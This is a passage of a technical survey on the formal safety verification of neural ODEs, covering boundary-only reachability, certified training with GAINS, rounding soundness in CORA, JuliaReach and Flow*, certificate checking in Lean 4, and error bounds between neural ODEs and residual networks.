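A third rule shifts the centre of the box slightly in each direction, recomputes the enclosure and cuts the coordinate for which the width changes most. It needed only three iterations on the attractor, but it failed on four of the six benchmarks, including the linear spiral. For a linear system, the width of an interval enclosure depends on the size of the starting box, not its position, so the measured changes are zero apart from numerical error and give no basis for choosing a coordinate. The rule also needs $n$ extra enclosures per cut, which is 12 for the cartpole.

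### Propagating only the boundary

The flow maps the boundary of the starting set onto the boundary of the reachable set, so a tool can propagate only the boundary, which can reduce the number of pieces needed when splitting. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) traces this method to earlier work on ordinary differential equations. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) develops it for invertible networks, including neural ODEs, and extends it to some non-invertible networks.

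The main example is an ordinary network with two inputs and five tanh units that is invertible on the unit square. Interval arithmetic proved the safety property with the square cut into 10,000 equal cells, and also with only its boundary cut into 400 pieces.

The advantage of using only the boundary shrinks as the dimension grows. If each side of an $n$-dimensional box is cut into $k$ parts, the whole box has $k^n$ pieces and its $2n$ faces have $2n\,k^{n-1}$, so the boundary has fewer pieces only if $k$ is larger than $2n$. For $n = 2$ and $k = 100$, it has 25 times fewer. For a 12-state model with each side cut in half, the whole box has 4,096 pieces and the boundary has 49,152. Boundary pieces produce less excess and so may need fewer cuts, but CORA's boundary runs in the 2025 comparison still took much longer than its full-set runs.

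Liang and colleagues also require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This condition is sufficient in two dimensions but not in three. For example, a hollow ball is simply connected, but the boundary of a reachable set could lie in the shell while the interior fills the unsafe hollow. Convex safe sets such as boxes avoid this problem, because every interior point of the reachable set lies on a segment between two boundary points.

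An enclosure of the reachable set's boundary can miss an unsafe region that lies entirely inside the set. For a neural ODE, a tool can rule this out by following one point of a connected unsafe region backwards in time. If that point comes from outside the starting set and the region doesn't touch the boundary of the reachable set, no trajectory from the starting set ends in the region.

A complete image classifier cannot be invertible, because it turns 784 pixels into ten scores. Liang and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition under which every boundary point of the output set comes from the boundary of the input set. It holds for networks in which each layer is no wider than the one before, has a full-rank weight matrix and uses a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh. ReLU doesn't qualify, because it sends all negative inputs to zero. In a small sigmoid network, applying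 the method after the first layer narrowed the two final intervals by about 5% and 10%.

### Training models to be verifiable

*Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) changes the model and its solver to make verification easier. An ordinary adaptive solver adjusts its step size according to an error estimate, so different starting states lead to a continuous range of step sizes. The paper's solver can only keep the current step size, or multiply or divide it by a fixed whole number.

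Their tool, GAINS, records every combination of time and step size that the solver might reach and bounds the states at each one. Suppose the final time is 1, the first step is 1/2 and the step size changes by a fixed factor of 2. If the bounds do not settle whether the solver accepts the first step, GAINS follows both cases. In one, the solver reaches time 1/2, and in the other, it stays at time 0 and retries with a step of 1/4. When two paths reach the same time with the same step size, GAINS merges them.

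Without merging, the number of paths grows exponentially with the final time $T$. Zeqiri and colleagues give a running time with merging that grows in proportion to $d + T^2\log^2 T$, where $d$ is the number of states. They applied the method to high-dimensional neural ODEs that classify MNIST digits and clothing images or forecast time series. GAINS bounds the states with intervals or linear functions. Its guarantee covers only the steps of this particular solver, whereas NNVODE and TNODEV aim to enclose the exact solution.

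The same bounds can guide training. Ordinary training lowers the loss on each example, while certified training lowers an upper bound on the loss over all permitted perturbations. For a correct class $t$ with score $y_t$, Zeqiri and colleagues use the loss

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i\neq t} e^{\,y_i - y_t}\Big)$$

In the earlier two-class example, the box allowed the rival class to win by 0.2, although the right class always led by at least 0.6. The box therefore gives a worst-case loss of 0.80, while the true worst-case loss is at most 0.44. Training on the bound penalizes this looseness even though the model is already robust, so it favours weights for which simple bounds are tight. This often lowers accuracy. Zeqiri and colleagues note that standard networks show severe drops in accuracy when trained for robustness.

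*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) pursues the same aim by adjusting the weights of a trained model, and *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) does so by training networks that can be verified without set propagation. Smaller weights should also help zonotope tools because they reduce the second derivatives. But a model trained to have tight interval bounds may not have the tightest zonotope enclosure, because rotation loosens interval bounds, while a zonotope can represent it exactly.

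## Can the resulting certificate be trusted?

A "safe" verdict for a neural ODE can be trusted only if the algorithm is mathematically sound, the program remains sound despite rounding errors, and the analysed model is the one that runs. The first condition is the best supported, although a few published formulas, such as the 2013 rule for order reduction, are unsound as written.

### Do the tools control rounding errors?

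Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a program that adds the intervals $[0.1,\,0.1]$ and $[0.2,\,0.2]$ without controlling the rounding returns an interval that contains only this number and misses 0.3. Rigorous interval arithmetic rounds every lower end down and every upper end up, so the result always contains the true value.

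*Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016*, by Althoff and Grebenyuk, states that CORA ignores rounding errors, including in its new interval class. For tanh, the class evaluates the function at both ends of the interval and uses the results without correcting for rounding. Rounding tanh correctly is hard because nobody knows in advance how many extra digits the program must compute to decide the last one. The 2016 release notes advise users who care about machine precision to buy INTLAB, the toolbox that CORA had relied on until then. *Manual v2026*, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, still describes CORA as a toolbox for the "prototypical design" of algorithms. Without a newer statement to the contrary, it is safest to assume that CORA still ignores rounding errors. NNV passes its nonlinear ODE blocks to CORA, so its results have the same weakness.

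The practical effect of rounding is probably small, although a result computed without bounding it is not strictly a proof. One operation in double precision has a relative error of at most about $10^{-16}$, so even a million such errors add up to only about $10^{-10}$. The excess in a nonlinear enclosure is typically far larger and absorbs them, unless the dynamics are strongly expanding. A linear block has less room for error because its zonotope is otherwise exact, but rounding is still unlikely to invalidate a property that holds by a margin of 0.001.

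There is evidence of a larger problem with JuliaReach. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, ran the solver that JuliaReach uses on $x' = x^2$ with $x(0) = 1$. The exact solution is $1/(1-t)$, which equals $8/7 \approx 1.14285714$ at time 1/8. Without a warning, the solver returned the interval $[1.14285534,\,1.14285536]$, which misses the true value by about 76 times the interval's width. For the same equation with a different starting set, Flow* reported "safe" for a condition that one trajectory violates by about $5\times10^{-8}$.

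Qian and Platzer attribute such failures partly to intricate floating-point algorithms. Ordinary rounding cannot explain gaps this large within five steps, so the programs must also be computing or applying some error bound incorrectly. The examples do not show whether JuliaReach rounds its intervals outwards, but they weaken the 2022 comparison, in which JuliaReach gave the tightest sets on every nonlinear benchmark. A solver that leaves out part of the error also produces tight sets. It is unknown whether this fault affected those benchmarks.

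### What can sampling tests detect?

A common test is to simulate many trajectories and check that the enclosure contains them all. Xie and Alanwar did this for every set they certified, using random points and corners, and found no violations. If a share $p$ of the starting states leads outside the enclosure, $N$ random runs all miss the fault with probability $(1-p)^N$.

In the worked step for $x' = -x + 2\tanh(x)$, leaving out the linearization error gave the unsound set $[0.4378,\,0.6496]$, which excludes the lowest true end state, 0.4373. Only starting states between 0.4 and about 0.4005, or 0.23% of the starting set, end outside this set. A thousand random runs have about a 10% chance of missing them all, but a single run from the corner at 0.4 finds the fault.

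Random sampling gets much weaker in higher dimensions. With 12 state variables, a random point has a $0.05^{12}$ chance, about 2 in $10^{16}$, of lying in the 5% of the range nearest a given corner in every coordinate. A tool can test all 4,096 corners, but in a nonlinear system the worst starting state may not be a corner.

Simulation also cannot reveal a missing error term if overapproximation from another source covers it, and the same program may then fail on a different system where the enclosure is tighter. Simulations also have their own errors, so the gap of $1.8\times10^{-6}$ in the JuliaReach example could go unnoticed with a solver tolerance of $10^{-3}$, MATLAB's default. Equations with known solutions make better tests, and a single such equation exposed the faults in both JuliaReach and Flow*.

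### Interval bounds from an ordinary solver

TNODEV computes its interval bounds by simulating a system with twice as many variables as the original. Sayed and colleagues run this simulation with an ordinary numerical solver and do not add the solver's error to the bounds.

For the scalar example, one step of Euler's method with length 0.1 moves the upper end of the starting interval from 0.6 to

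$$0.6 + 0.1\,f(0.6) = 0.6474$$

but the true end state is 0.6484, so the computed interval is unsound. Practical solvers are far more accurate than a single Euler step, but their error estimates carry no guarantee.

A validated solver would close this gap. It should suit the task well because the larger system starts from a single point, so the solver would have to enclose only its own small errors. The Jacobian bounds would also need to be validated, since they come from a CORA tube.

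### Checking each result separately

Proving a whole reachability tool correct is difficult, and the proof would need updating whenever the code changed. Qian and Platzer instead check each result. The tool computes an enclosure as usual and exports a certificate, which a separate program verifies. Solvers for logical satisfiability problems already work this way.

The certificate contains a Taylor model for each time step. The checker confirms that each model encloses the solution during its step and that the set at the end of one step lies inside the starting set of the next. It can then confirm that the enclosures imply the safety condition.

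To check one step, it uses the Picard operator, which takes a candidate trajectory $g$ and returns

$$(\mathbb{P}g)(t) = x_0 + \int_0^t f(g(s))\,ds$$

The exact solution is the one function that this operator leaves unchanged. Take $x' = x^2$ with starting states $z$ between 1 and 1.25, and a step of 1/8. The candidate enclosure is $z + z^2t$ with an error of up to 0.125 in either direction. Applying the operator to any function in this enclosure gives a function whose error lies between −0.047 and 0.083. The operator therefore maps the enclosure into itself, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that it contains the exact solution. Conservative linearization uses similar reasoning when it checks that the computed error set fits inside the guessed one.

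Qian and Platzer express these proofs in differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for statements about differential equations. They prove that every enclosure that passes the Picard test with some margin has a proof in this logic. They also built two checkers, with help from an AI model. One runs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover with a small trusted core. The other is a compiled program written in the proof assistant Lean 4, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid statements. Because of that proof, users of the Lean checker don't need to trust its code, though they must still trust Lean's compiler and logical core.

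The Lean checker accepted these four certificates, among others, all of them from the Taylor-model tool Ariadne:

| System | State variables | Time steps | Certificate size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 372 | 6 MiB | 16 s |
| Coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 1,427 | 229 MiB | 399 s |
| Laub–Loomis enzyme model, widest starting set | 7 | 329 | 163 MiB | 586 s |
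| Robertson chemical reaction, third version | 3 | 134,888 | 767 MiB | 1,833 s |

KeYmaera X was much slower than Lean. On the first version of the Robertson problem, it took 459 seconds for 10 of the 10,001 steps. At that rate, the full certificate would take more than five days, compared with 103 seconds in Lean. On the other systems, KeYmaera X usually could not finish even one step in a reasonable time.

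The Lean checker accepted all 8 certificates from Ariadne and rejected all 9 from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected enclosure may still be correct, since it could contain every trajectory and fail the Picard test. A fault in the code that extracts the certificates could also cause a rejection. The two wrong enclosures of $x' = x^2$ are stronger evidence than these rejections because they involve no extraction.

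None of the 17 certificates concerns a neural ODE or a zonotope. The checkers accept only polynomial equations, and Qian and Platzer leave set-based tools such as CORA to future work. The restriction to polynomials is less severe than it looks, because the derivative of tanh is a polynomial in tanh itself. For the two-layer network, let $y = \tanh(W_1x + b_1)$. Then

$$x' = W_2y + b_2, \qquad y_k' = (1 - y_k^2)\,\big(W_1(W_2y + b_2)\big)_k$$

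This is a polynomial system with one extra variable per hidden unit, so the nonlinear spiral would have 12 variables instead of two. Checking time seems to rise steeply with the number of variables. The starting values of $y$ would still need an enclosure because they involve tanh.

### Does the solver follow the exact flow?

Even a perfectly checked certificate from CORA or NNV would describe the exact solution of the differential equation. The deployed model approximates that solution with a solver that takes finite steps, and the error can be large.

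Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, trained neural ODEs with different step sizes on two synthetic datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and then changed the solver. When the training step was too large, switching to a more accurate solver sharply reduced the model's accuracy, because the weights had adapted to the original solver's errors. On one synthetic dataset, a training step of 1/8 produced trajectories that crossed, which exact solutions never do, while a step of 1/256 produced smooth ones. Each dataset had a critical step size below which switching to a more accurate solver made no clear difference.

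For a model trained above this critical step size, a certificate for the exact flow applies to a different and usually worse classifier than the deployed one. Users can test for this before verification by halving the solver's step size and measuring accuracy again. Ott and colleagues run a similar check every 50 iterations during training and reduce the step size if accuracy drops.

Stable accuracy does not prove that the two outputs are close for every input. One solution is to verify the solver's steps, as GAINS does. Another is to bound the difference between the solver and the exact flow, and enlarge the certified set by that amount.

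### The error bound for a single Euler step

A residual network adds the output of each block to the block's input. With one block, it computes $u + f(u)$, which is also the result of solving $x' = f(x)$ from 0 to 1 in a single Euler step. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the difference between the two models. Along a trajectory, the chain rule gives $x'' = f'(x)f(x)$, where $f'$ is the Jacobian, so Taylor's theorem yields

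$$\Phi(1,u) = u + f(u) + \varepsilon(u), \qquad \varepsilon(u) = \tfrac12\,f'(x(t^*))\,f(x(t^*))$$

for some unknown time $t^*$ between 0 and 1.

With several state variables, this formula is not quite right, because each coordinate may need a different $t^*$. The error is still a weighted average of $\frac12 f'(x)f(x)$ along the trajectory, so any convex set that contains all these values also contains the error. Sayed and colleagues use a box, which is convex, in their example, so that result is unaffected.

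To transfer a property from the neural ODE to the residual network, the tool proceeds as follows:

1. Enclose the reachable tube of the neural ODE from time 0 to time 1.
2. Enclose $\frac12 f'(x)f(x)$ over the tube in a convex set $E$.
3. Enclose the neural ODE's reachable set at time 1 in a set $\Omega$.
4. Form the Minkowski sum of $\Omega$ and $-E$, where $-E$ contains the negative of every error in $E$.
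5. If this larger set lies inside the safe set, the residual network is safe.

To go from the residual network to the neural ODE, the tool encloses the network's outputs and adds $E$ itself.

In the scalar example, an Euler step of length 0.1 changes the factor $\frac12$ to $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$. The error over the tube then lies between 0.0008 and 0.0013. The exact reachable set is $[0.4373,\,0.6484]$, and subtracting every possible error gives $[0.4360,\,0.6476]$. The actual Euler outputs range over $[0.4360,\,0.6474]$, so the transfer adds very little excess.

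Sayed and colleagues tested their method on the five-dimensional attractor, using CORA to compute the enclosures. The largest error in any coordinate was 0.064, and they proved the safety property in both directions. They compared this with a bound from *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022), which multiplies the largest error by $(e^L - 1)/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $f$. For the attractor $L$ is 3.62, so the bound is 0.64. They could not have proved the property with this bound, because enlarging a set by 0.64 on each side makes it at least 1.28 wide, and the safe set is only 0.4 wide in the first coordinate.

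That bound also covers solvers that take $N$ Euler steps, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. For the attractor, 64 steps would reduce it to 0.01. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) gives a bound of the same form and notes that Runge–Kutta methods allow tighter ones.

Transferring a certificate from the neural ODE to the residual network is more useful than the reverse, because it turns a certificate for the exact flow into one for a discrete model that someone can run. The reverse transfer saves less work than it seems to, because the error bound already requires the neural ODE's reachable tube, and computing that tube normally also gives the reachable set at time 1.

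### Does the model match the process?

When a neural ODE models a physical process, proving a property of the model does not by itself prove it of the process. Ott and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained to predict which of three valleys a simulated particle, slowed by friction, will end in. In the true equations, each valley has a resting point that attracts nearby trajectories. The trained model had no such points and pushed the three classes towards different regions, because many different equations can produce the right labels. An attempt to prove that the model's trajectories settle down would fail, although the real particle does come to rest.

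Even a small error in the learned rates of change can matter. Suppose they are wrong by up to 0.01 and nearby trajectories separate at a rate $\mu$. After time $T$, the model and the process can differ by as much as

$$0.01\cdot\frac{e^{\mu T} - 1}{\mu}$$

Over five time units, this is about 0.29 for $\mu = 0.57$ and 0.012 for $\mu = -0.83$, the two rates from the scalar example. A tighter enclosure of the model does not reduce this difference.

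If the true equations are known, a tool can account for the model's error in the rates of change by adding a bounded disturbance, as Abate and colleagues do. But people often train a neural ODE because they don't know the equations, and then they can compare the model only with measurements. CORA's 2026 version can fit a model to data and establish reachset conformance. This means adding enough uncertainty for the model's reachable sets to contain the recorded behaviour, though unrecorded behaviour may still fall outside them.
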